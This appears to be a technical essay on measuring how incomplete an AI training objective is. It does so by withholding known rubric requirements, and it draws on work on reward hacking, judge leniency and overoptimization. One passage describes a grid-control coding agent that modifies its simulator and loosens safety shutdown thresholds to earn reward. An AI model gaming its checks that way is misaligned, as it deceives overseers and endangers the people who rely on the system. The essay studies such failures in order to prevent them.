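# Withholding known requirements to estimate how incomplete an AI objective is

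## Incomplete objectives and what withholding a requirement can measure

Developers train an AI system toward a stated objective that almost never contains everything they want. A complete statement of human preferences is impractical and perhaps impossible, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which models such partial objectives mathematically. It is hard to measure how much is missing because nobody has written the missing part down. One way to estimate it is for designers to withhold some requirements they do know, optimize the system for the rest, and see what happens to the withheld ones.

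Suppose a designer wants a model that answers medical questions and has written down ten requirements. An answer should list the likely causes, name the warning signs, give correct doses, explain technical terms, and so on. The designer trains the model on eight of the ten and withholds the other two, which are that an answer should ask for missing information and leave out anything useless to the patient. After training, the designer grades the model on those two. If the scores have dropped, training on an incomplete list has probably damaged something outside the list. That is a reason to worry about the full list of ten, which is surely incomplete too.

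### How the objective reaches the model

An objective specification states what developers optimize a system for. It may be a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human judgments (usually choices between two answers) to score any new answer with a single number. It may also be a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading a response, or a constitution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses "constitution" for principles that apply to every input and "rubric" mainly for criteria that fit a particular prompt or domain. One example of a constitution is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), written for the company's general-access Claude models. A suite of tests often serves as the specification for a coding system, and the prompt serves as the specification for a model that has already been trained.

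These forms differ in how easily a designer can withhold a requirement. With a rubric, the designer can quickly delete a line. A reward model encodes whatever the human raters cared about somewhere in its parameters and outputs one opaque score, so the designer has to change the training data or build separate reward models for separate requirements.

Reinforcement learning is the step that turns the specification into behavior. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to one prompt. Each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 answers per prompt and had a second model, the judge, grade them against a rubric for that prompt, typically of 7 to 20 items. The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is then

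reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Gunjal and colleagues give an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Aggregation is the rule that combines the separate verdicts into one reward. They also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

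The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect training. Once a requirement is removed from the rubric, an answer that meets it earns no more than an otherwise equal answer that does not. The requirement's score can still change, but only because meeting it tends to accompany or conflict with something that does earn reward.

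### Trained, withheld and unknown requirements

The eight requirements that stay in the medical rubric are trained requirements. The two that the designer removes and uses only for scoring are withheld requirements. Unknown requirements are things the designer wants, or would want on reflection, that nobody has written down. Nobody can give a current example, since naming one makes it known, but there are past examples. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of one checklist method added criteria against off-topic content after seeing their models produce wordy preambles.

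Withheld requirements serve as stand-ins for unknown ones, and the designer can score them. Most of the method's difficulty arises because somebody thought of the withheld requirements, while nobody has thought of the ones they stand for.

Removing a line from a rubric also doesn't always withhold the requirement. Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a remaining duplicate can still reward the same behavior. If the medical rubric also contains "keeps the answer focused", training still partly covers the requirement about useless material.

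### Two measurements that can disagree

The withheld-score change is the model's score on a withheld requirement after training minus its score before training. The omission cost is the requirement's score in a model trained on all ten requirements minus its score in the model trained on eight, so measuring it requires a second training run. In the invented figures below, each score is the percentage of test answers that meet the requirement.

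| Withheld requirement | Before training | After training on eight | After training on ten | Withheld-score change | Omission cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing information | 40 | 52 | 75 | +12 | 23 |
| Contains nothing useless | 60 | 42 | 45 | −18 | 3 |

The model's score for asking for missing information rose from 40 to 52, although nothing rewarded it. Full training would have raised the score to 75, so leaving the requirement out kept it 23 points lower. A designer who looked only at the 12-point gain would conclude that the omission did no harm.

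The reverse holds for the requirement against useless material. The score fell by 18 points when that requirement was withheld, but including it would have prevented only 3 points of that drop. Most of the drop comes from the other requirements, which encourage longer answers whether or not the rubric penalizes padding.

In a very similar case, Ryu and colleagues trained a small language model on medical questions, with rubrics that mostly listed content to include. They then measured precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Precision served as a withheld requirement, although nobody had removed it from a longer list. It fell from 46.6 to 25.5, a withheld-score change of −21.1. In another run, they added two general criteria to every rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness, but precision still ended at only 27.6. The omission cost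 on that comparison is 2.1 points.

Instead of adding lines to the rubric, they also tried making the reward a weighted harmonic mean of rubric coverage and precision, so that a high value of one could not make up for a very low value of the other. Precision then ended at 49.0, and coverage ended almost exactly where it had with the ordinary rubric. The omission cost measured against this run is 23.5. The two omission costs differ by a factor of eleven even though the gap and the damaged model are the same in both comparisons, so an omission cost means little until the designer specifies how the full objective would have included the requirement.

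### New prompts, old criteria

Withholding requirements is easy to confuse with holding back data for testing, which is routine in machine learning. Ryu and colleagues held back data, training on 12,519 medical prompts and testing on 1,391 others, each with a rubric of the same kind. On the unseen prompts, rubric coverage rose from 22.6 to 35.7. The grader was a stronger model than the one that had supplied the training rewards, so the model had not just learned to score well with a weak grader. By the usual standard the training had worked, because what the model learned carried over to new questions.

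Precision fell on those same test prompts. The answers had grown almost four times as long, and when a grader compared them with the untrained model's answers without using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's only 3.1% of the time. Even ten thousand test prompts, graded on the old criteria, would only have confirmed the rise in coverage with a smaller margin of error.

A careful experiment needs held-out prompts to test whether behavior carries over to new inputs, as well as withheld requirements to test what happens to things the objective does not mention. The designer should grade the two withheld medical requirements on questions the model has not seen, since memorized answers could otherwise be mistaken for a change in general behavior.

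### Three reasons a high score can mislead

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to capture. One cause is a missing requirement, since even a grader that applies a rubric faithfully will miss what the rubric leaves out. Withholding a known requirement imitates this cause. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three leading models compare a medically trained model with the original model from before that training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

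A judge can also misjudge a requirement that is in the rubric. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit anyway. To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on some criterion and deleted the content that criterion required. One judge still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and a newer one in 69.8%. When they deleted generic sentences instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively, so the required content had some effect on the verdicts, but surprisingly little.

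Bad aggregation can make a score misleading even when every criterion is present and every verdict is right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete urgent warning signs has a weight of 10. Stating that the pain followed an accident, which the patient has just said, has a weight of 8, and mentioning whiplash or muscle strain has a weight of 7. Under a weighted sum, a model can more than make up for omitting the important warning signs by including the other two details, because that answer scores 15 on these three criteria and an answer with only the warning signs scores 10.

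Any of these causes can lower a withheld score. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the reversal they saw to what the rubrics failed to specify. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes part of that explanation. It grouped the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, so that several had to be met together, and this recovered about a third of the loss on physicians' criteria outside the training rubric. At least some of a drop like that therefore comes from the aggregation rule, and it would be wrong to attribute that part to requirements missing from the list.

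Grading errors can also hide a decline in a model's performance. While training a model, Yang and colleagues graded it on a separate medical benchmark with its own physician-written criteria. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers on the same criteria peaked at 31.2% and then fell. A designer who grades withheld requirements with the training judge may therefore record an improvement that a better judge would not find.

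### Harm, cost and number

There are three quantities the method might estimate, and each needs stronger assumptions than the one before.

The most modest question is whether optimization harms what the objective leaves out. The designer can answer this for the two withheld medical requirements by comparing their scores before and after training, provided the judge is sound. To extend the answer to unknown requirements, the designer has to assume that their scores would tend to move in the same direction as the withheld ones.

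The loss caused by a typical omission is harder to estimate. It requires the second training run and a common scale, since losing 20 points on emergency advice is not equivalent to losing 20 points on tidy formatting. The size of the effect, not just its direction, must also carry over to the unknown requirements. The usual justification is exchangeability, the assumption that withheld and unknown requirements behave as if drawn at random from one pool. If it holds, the average loss from the withheld requirements estimates the average loss from the unknown ones. An obvious reason to doubt it is that designers probably write down the important and easily stated requirements first, so the unwritten ones may be of a different kind.

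The number of missing requirements is the hardest quantity to estimate, and even exchangeability is not enough to estimate it. If two withheld requirements each account for a loss of 10 points, there could still be one unknown requirement or fifty, because the designer's choice to withhold two gives no information about how many others exist. Estimating the number requires further evidence about how requirements are discovered, such as how often people working separately think of the same ones.

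The method also needs a rule for what counts as one requirement. For the car-accident case, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combines the 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency, weighing possible causes, describing the expected tests, and communicating clearly. The content is the same except for a failure condition added to each group. A designer who forgot all the expected tests would be missing one requirement out of four, or several out of 32.

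## How optimizing part of an objective affects the rest

When the score on a withheld requirement falls, it is usually because meeting that requirement takes up a limited resource, such as answer length or the reader's attention, that the system can use for requirements that still earn reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this competition and proved how far it can lower performance on the unrewarded requirements.

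### A model with a shared budget

The world in the model has L numerical attributes, and a person's utility rises whenever any of them rises. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum. The person gives the AI a proxy, a substitute objective that includes only J of the L attributes (J < L). The AI then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest value.

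Theorem 1 says that if this process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy score, so the supposed final state wasn't the best one available. The person may still be better off than before, because the gains on the included attributes can outweigh the losses on the omitted ones.

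Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the person eventually loses an arbitrarily large amount of utility. For every level of utility, however low, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact. Here that means roughly that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit within the set, so any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. If this holds, then for any chosen level, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below, provided some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes.

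The proof uses a similar exchange. Because the collection is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the AI can lower an omitted attribute and raise an included one, reaching a higher proxy score than any state in the collection. An AI that keeps approaching the best possible proxy score therefore has to leave the collection. The condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the AI can maximize while utility keeps returning to the chosen level.

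A weaker result holds without a budget. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Leaving terms out of the true reward usually doesn't produce such a proxy. If the AI may choose any randomized policy, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Otherwise, some improvement in the proxy lowers the true reward, though training might never come near it. Theorem 2 is stronger because it implies that complete optimization has to end in harm.

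### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The proxy is A + B.

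Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the recommender starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. The squares then add up to exactly 100, and utility is 16. The floor matters because −3 and 3 have the same square, so without it a lower value could use more of the budget.

By Theorem 1, maximizing A + B drives C and D to zero. A and B share the whole budget, and each ends at the square root of 50, or about 7.07.

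| State | A | B | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After maximizing A + B | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| After maximizing A + B + C | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.32 |
| After maximizing A + B + C + D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Suppose the designers know about C and withhold it, but have never thought of D. C and D both fall by 7, so the change in C's withheld score is an exact estimate of the change in D. The inference works because C and D enter the model in the same way and start at the same value, which is the strictest form of exchangeability.

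Utility can rise even as C falls. If the recommender takes equally from C and D, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5 and C has already lost 2 points. Utility is back at 16 when A and B reach 7 and C and D are down to 1. Raising the proxy the rest of the way, from 14 to 14.14, lowers utility by another 1.86 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain these early gains with what they call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of budget spent on an attribute. At the start, moving a little budget from C to A gains seven times as much utility as it loses. At 5 each, the sensitivities are equal, and moving more budget from C to A reduces utility. A lower withheld score therefore shows that optimization is taking from C, but the designers need the other scores to judge whether the trade was worthwhile.

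The designers can also train on A + B + C to measure the effect of leaving C out. C scores 5.77 in that run and zero when omitted, so its omission cost is 5.77. Omitting C lowers total utility from 17.32 to 14.14, a loss of 3.18. If the designers had also known about D, they could have reached 20, which is 2.68 more than with A + B + C. The loss from omitting C therefore overstates the loss from omitting D by about 19%. This happens because total utility is 10√n with n attributes in the proxy, so each added attribute raises it by less than the one before.

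With nine unknown attributes instead of one, both training runs would end with the same values of A, B and C, and the loss from dropping C would still be 3.18. But the best attainable utility would be 34.64, so the designers would fall short of it by 17.32 points instead of 2.68.

### When the withheld attribute misleads

The agreement between C and D depends on both competing with A and B for the same budget. Suppose instead that people who watch for longer also join discussion groups, so that each unit added to A also adds two units of D without using any of the budget. Maximizing A + B still takes A and B to 7.07 and C to zero, and the recommender still allocates nothing to D directly. But the 6.07 increase in A puts D at 12.14. C has fallen by 7 while D has risen by 5.14, and utility has risen from 16 to 26.28. If each unit added to A brought only one unit of D, D would end at 6.07, a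 fall of 0.93 compared with C's fall of 7.

Although the designers would be too pessimistic about the direction of D's score, they would underestimate the utility lost by omitting D. Training on A + B + C would leave D at 9.55 and utility at 26.87. If the objective also included D, the recommender would put most of the budget into A, because A now produces D, and utility would reach 32.64. Omitting D therefore lowers utility by 5.77. The designers can't see D, so they would still measure a loss of 3.18 from dropping C.

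D might also lie outside the shared budget. Suppose it depends entirely on human moderators and stays at 7 whatever the recommender does, while A, B and C share a budget of 51, the sum of their squares at the start. Maximizing A + B raises A and B to 5.05 each and lowers C to zero. C has again fallen by 7, but D hasn't changed, and utility has risen to 17.10. Utility is 2.27 points lower than it would be after training on A + B + C, so omitting C reduces utility, while omitting D has no effect on it.

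In these examples, C makes D's score look worse than it is. It would be more dangerous if C made D's score look better than it is, which would happen if C were the by-product of watch time. The designers would then see C, the requirement they withheld, rise from 7 to 12.14 while D fell to zero.

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who may neglect creative thinking because no test measures it. When the employer can measure basic skills without error, and the teachers would do some of both kinds of teaching anyway, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

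pay rate = value of basic skills − (value of creative thinking × displacement).

The values are those of one more unit of effort, and displacement is how much effort on creative thinking is lost for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. Displacement is positive when the tasks are substitutes, zero when they are independent, and negative when they are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier. Withholding C in effect measures displacement for C. The designers need to know displacement for D, but they can't tell from C's score whether D is a substitute, a complement or independent. Experiments with several reward models can measure such trade-offs, but only between requirements that someone has already named.

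Theorem 1 also describes an extreme case, in which the AI gives up everything the proxy omits. Wang and Huang (2026) analyze an AI that keeps some concern for the true objective in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the AI's behavior. The AI weights an evaluated quality by λ times its reward weight plus (1 − λ) times its true weight, and an unevaluated quality by only the second term. If λ is 0.5 and all the original weights are 1, the four-attribute recommender ends with A and B at 6.32 and C and D at 3.16. Utility is 18.97, so users gain overall even though C and D each lose 3.84.

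Wang and Huang prove that an unevaluated quality gets no more effort than it would under the ideal allocation. They compare effort with the ideal rather than the starting point, so their result concerns the omission cost and doesn't determine the withheld-score change. For example, a weak recommender that starts at 1 on every attribute would raise C to 3.16 under the same weights, although training on all four attributes would have raised it to 5. Wang and Huang accept that unevaluated qualities can "free-ride" on effort spent on related ones, as D does on watch time, but conclude that this reduces the distortion without eliminating it.

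### How much a safe reward has to specify

A designer who finds that omitting C is harmful can put C back and look for the next omission. How much this helps depends on how much there is to specify. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe reward must contain.

They compare two baselines. An untrained policy achieves little, but it is mostly harmless because it lacks the competence to do damage. A highly capable agent that optimizes a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes does much worse, and they take the value of its results to be close to zero. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between those baselines. To stay above it, the reward needs at least

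bits ≥ (1 / p) × [v log₂(v / b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) / (1 − b))].

In this formula, v is the safety threshold, and b is the average value from optimizing the best unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. The bracketed term grows as safe outcomes become harder to find by chance. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent can bring it about if it tries, and p is the highest of these averages. Any one good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the reward has to identify many alternatives, roughly 1/p of them.

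With invented values of 0.5 for v and 0.01 for b, the bracket comes to 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.33 million bits. A human rater's choice between two given answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, the minimum rises to 2.33 billion.

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the reward in advance, that the reward depends only on outcomes, and that the agent knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected reward. It also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is. The least realistic assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout.

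Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups that share a value. The bound keeps its form, but p now measures how easily the agent can reach a group. Their argument that p stays tiny covers only the case where all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments, so that a group is no easier to reach than a single member. Broad groups probably don't meet this condition. A capable agent could bring about some version of "the power stays on" in almost any environment. If all those versions had the same value, p would be close to 1 and the large multiplier would disappear.

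The estimate for a coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, is also much less certain than the theorem. It starts from the terabytes needed to write out one outcome in full, but the formula depends on the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is about 20 if one outcome in a million is safe. The requirement could still be enormous, but nobody has measured the quantities that would determine its size.

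Even so, the bound is a reason not to infer too much from each successful repair. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent for an electricity grid whose reward is based on outages and passed simulation tests. The agent modifies the simulator and loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns. A designer who notices can forbid both. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can typically patch any particular failure, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Each added requirement supplies some of the missing information, but the resulting improvement doesn't show how much is still missing. A general requirement that covers a class of outcomes should also help far more than a ban on one exploit.

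Wang and Huang expect the list of qualities to check to grow as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in new ways. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If a fixed share of pairs creates a new quality to check, and the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of qualities that designers evaluate falls toward zero. Wang and Huang propose a test that would be a withholding experiment: give the same base model larger sets of tools and measure its quality on held-out dimensions.

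*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which an objective that includes every attribute can still lead to catastrophe because it misstates how they trade off. A milder version occurs in the original recommender if the designers include all four attributes but give C and D a weight of only 0.1. A and B then end at 7.04 each and C and D at 0.70 each, for a utility of 15.48, which is still below the starting value of 16.

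However, designers don't have to fix an objective once and optimize it to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility keeps improving if the person repeatedly updates the proxy to include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, as long as the AI wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. This requires knowing the sensitivity of every attribute, so it doesn't work for unknown ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that optimizing even a reward with very little information can beat the best untrained policy if the optimization is weak enough, provided that the equally good untrained policies sometimes differ in how well they actually do.

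Stopping early would help the recommender too, and the withheld attribute, C, can help the designers decide when to stop. Suppose again that the recommender optimizes A + B and takes equally from C and D. The designers can't see D, so they stop when A + B + C peaks, at 15.81. C and D are then at 3.16 each, and utility is 18.97. The designers have stopped later than the best point, where utility was 20, but utility is still much higher than the 14.14 they would get by letting the optimization finish.

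## Choosing what to withhold, and when to read the result

The recommender example left two choices to its designers: which requirement to withhold, and how far to optimize before scoring it. Either can reverse the result, so designers should settle both before they see any scores. For the medical rubric with ten requirements, the procedure could be:

1. List every known requirement, including any that seem too obvious to write down. Record how important each one is and how a judge will score it.
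2. Group requirements that restate one another, and treat each group as one requirement from then on.
3. Split the groups at random into folds, for instance five folds of two. Designers who pick by hand will tend to pick whatever comes to mind easily.
4. Train one model on every fold except the first. Train another on the full list, from the same starting model, to measure the omission cost.
5. Score the withheld fold before training and at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Use unseen prompts and a judge that supplied none of the training rewards.
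6. Return that fold to the objective, withhold the next one, and train again from the original model until every fold has had a turn.

### Folds made of requirements

Steps 3 to 6 adapt cross-validation, a standard way to estimate how well a model will do on new data. An analyst divides the data into, say, five equal folds, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The average of the five scores is the estimate.

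Withholding requirements in regular rotation is better than drawing them at random for each run. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that random splitting adds noise when some data points are in the test set more often than others, and that giving them equal turns removes most of that noise. If the designer drew two of the ten requirements at random for each of five runs, about three would never be withheld.

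The five scores are not independent, because the runs have so much in common. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of an average over K random splits as

variance = σ² / K + τ × (K − 1) / K,

where σ² is the variance of one split's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits. More splits shrink the first term but can't bring the total below τ. With ordinary data τ can be small: in one of their experiments on real data, 20 splits were worth about 11 times as much test data. Folds of requirements will probably do worse. Any two of the five medical runs share six of their eight trained requirements, along with the starting model, the prompts and the judge. If τ is half of σ², five runs cut the variance by 40%, while five independent runs would cut it by 80%.

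The closest precedent is holding out whole domains, such as all the images from one hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes the usual version, in which the analyst trains one model per domain, leaving that domain out each time, and averages the results. The paper also states that averaging assumes the training and test domains come from a common distribution of domains, which amounts to assuming they are exchangeable. The average is fragile when there are few domains, and the survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) warns that results depend heavily on which domain the analyst holds out. A designer should therefore report the result for each requirement as well as the average.

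Every fold also requires a training run. The medical example needs six, or twelve if the designer repeats each run to see how much the results vary by chance. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids leaving out whole domains partly because of the extra training runs, and partly because with only two domains the method would remove much of the training data. A short list of requirements has the same problem. Withholding one of three removes a third of the objective, and the resulting model may be a poor guide to a system trained on all three.

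Finally, an average over withheld requirements usually counts each one equally, even though some matter more than others. Suppose an essential requirement with a weight of 1.0 falls by 20 points and an optional one with a weight of 0.3 rises by 10. The plain average is a fall of 5 points, and the weighted average is a fall of 13. Removing a heavily weighted criterion also disturbs training more, because GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt to the same spread, which shifts the removed criterion's influence to the remaining ones.

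### Duplicates that keep the reward alive

Step 2 deals with near-duplicate criteria, which can keep a deleted requirement in the reward. One rubric in the medical training data that Yang and colleagues used concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria require nearly the same thing, a statement that the condition becomes rare after about age five. One requires the fact, another the fact with an explanation, and the third the fact in a section titled "Upper Age Limit".

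Yang and colleagues met this problem while trying to reduce reward hacking. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random fraction f of the criteria from the reward at each training step and always keeps at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, since GRPO compares them with one another. If a requirement appears in r criteria and each drops out independently with probability f, the whole requirement disappears with probability

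f^r.

With f = 0.5 and r = 3, the chance is 0.125, so the age limit would leave the reward one time in eight, although the designer meant to remove it half the time. If the method removes exactly eight of the 16 criteria, the chance drops to 10%. The effect is stronger when a designer withholds two of ten lines at random. A requirement that occupies two of the lines disappears only if the draw picks exactly that pair, a 1 in 45 chance.

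Block dropout fixes this by removing the three criteria together, so the requirement disappears with probability f. Yang and colleagues turn the text of each criterion into a vector, link any two criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62, and treat each linked cluster as a block. They break up very large clusters. When they tried a threshold of 0.60, blocks often contained criteria that shared a broad topic but expressed different requirements.

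Wording is only a rough guide to redundancy, because two criteria can read differently and still reward the same answers. Yang and colleagues checked for this overlap on saved science answers by correlating the verdicts on each dropped criterion with those on the closest remaining criterion. The correlation averaged 0.41 when they dropped criteria independently and 0.07 when they dropped them in blocks with similar verdicts. The 0.07 is a best case, because the blocks they used in training were grouped by wording alone.

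A withholding experiment, though, should group only requirements that restate each other, not all those whose verdicts agree. Verdicts on two different requirements can agree because meeting one helps to meet the other, as watch time helped community well-being in one version of the recommender. Unknown requirements may get the same kind of help from the trained ones. A designer who withholds a requirement along with every requirement that helps to meet it will overestimate the harm that omissions do.

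### What Rubric Dropout achieved

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, some on medical prompts and others on science prompts. They tested the medical models on the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on 368 ResearchQA prompts that were absent from training. Two judges graded the answers every 20 training steps. One was the inexpensive model that supplied the training rewards, and the other was a stronger model from another company that cost 20 times as much.

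For the largest medical model, trained without dropout, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked early, at 31.2% near step 240. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Dropout slowed the decline in most cases. The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

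| Model | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With all criteria restored, the reward on the training prompts changed by at most 1.5 points. With 60% of the criteria removed, the largest medical model averaged 27.7, below its score without dropout. Block dropout at 50% beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of model size and subject.

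The science gains at 8B are large, but chance could account for many of the smaller differences. Yang and colleagues ran almost every configuration only once, but they trained the 4B medical model twice with each kind of 50% dropout. Independent dropout averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, and the lower score is no better than training without dropout. The 2.8-point advantage for blocks comes from the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

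Rubric Dropout also doesn't measure what happens to a withheld requirement, because it drops criteria only temporarily. It draws a new selection at every step, and many criteria are templates that recur across prompts, so a requirement missing from one prompt's reward is soon rewarded on another. On average, every criterion keeps its share of the objective. To use the method as a withholding experiment, a designer would have to remove the same blocks for the whole run.

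The gap between the judges shows how much more generous the training judge is, since both apply the same criteria to the same answers. It doesn't measure omission, because a requirement missing from those criteria affects neither score. The decline in the stronger judge's score is closer to a withheld measurement, since the benchmark rubrics share no criteria with the training rubrics. But nobody took the benchmark criteria out of a longer training list, and no run included them for comparison.

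### How long to train before scoring

The same curves show how much a result depends on the checkpoint. In the 8B science runs, 50% dropout improves the score by 2.3 points when each run is scored at its best checkpoint, and by 7 points when scores are averaged over steps 400 to 600. On the medical benchmark, the best checkpoints score practically the same, and the difference of about 2 points appears only later.

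Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured this rise and fall for reward models. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human raters, and its choices between answers served to train smaller proxies. The researchers then optimized language models against the proxies and watched the gold score. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. For it they found

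gold score = d × (α − βd),

where the starting model scores zero and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning βd becomes β log d, and the gains vanish at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits that second curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

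On a curve like this, every score below the peak occurs twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. A withheld score 5 points above its starting value may belong to a model that is still improving or to one that has lost most of its gains, so the designer needs checkpoints on both sides of the point where training would normally stop. KL divergence can help match checkpoints between runs, but only if the runs use the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

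More data can postpone the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 units of useful divergence. But in their experiments, as in those of Gao and colleagues, the proxy learned from the gold model's own choices, so its errors came from limited data and a limited model rather than an omitted requirement. If raters never consider a requirement, more of their comparisons won't add it, and the score on that requirement may start to fall at the same point as before.

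The designer should also choose the stopping point without looking at scores on the withheld requirements. *Autorubric* (2026) shows the problem with ordinary held-out prompts. It graded a model on 81 of them at ten checkpoints, picked the best checkpoint, and reported a rise from 0.756 to 0.795 on the same prompts. Some of that gain may be luck, because the highest of ten noisy scores is usually too high. Withheld requirements can still guide early stopping, as C did for the recommender. But once C is used for this, the designer needs another withheld requirement to estimate what happened to D.

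### How a withheld set wears out

Suppose the score for a withheld requirement, asking for missing information, falls, and the designer responds by adding a criterion about checking the patient's age and medication. The score recovers, but the rubric now covers part of the withheld requirement. The designer has made no such fix for unknown requirements, so the recovery doesn't show how well the AI meets them. This would happen even with a perfect judge and unlimited test prompts.

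When test prompts are limited, repeated revision also fits the system to chance features of the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave 20,000 examples random attributes and coin-flip labels, and set half of the examples aside as a holdout. They built a classifier from 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could do better than 50% on fresh data.

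Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls access to the holdout. For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout average with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided few of them reduce the budget.

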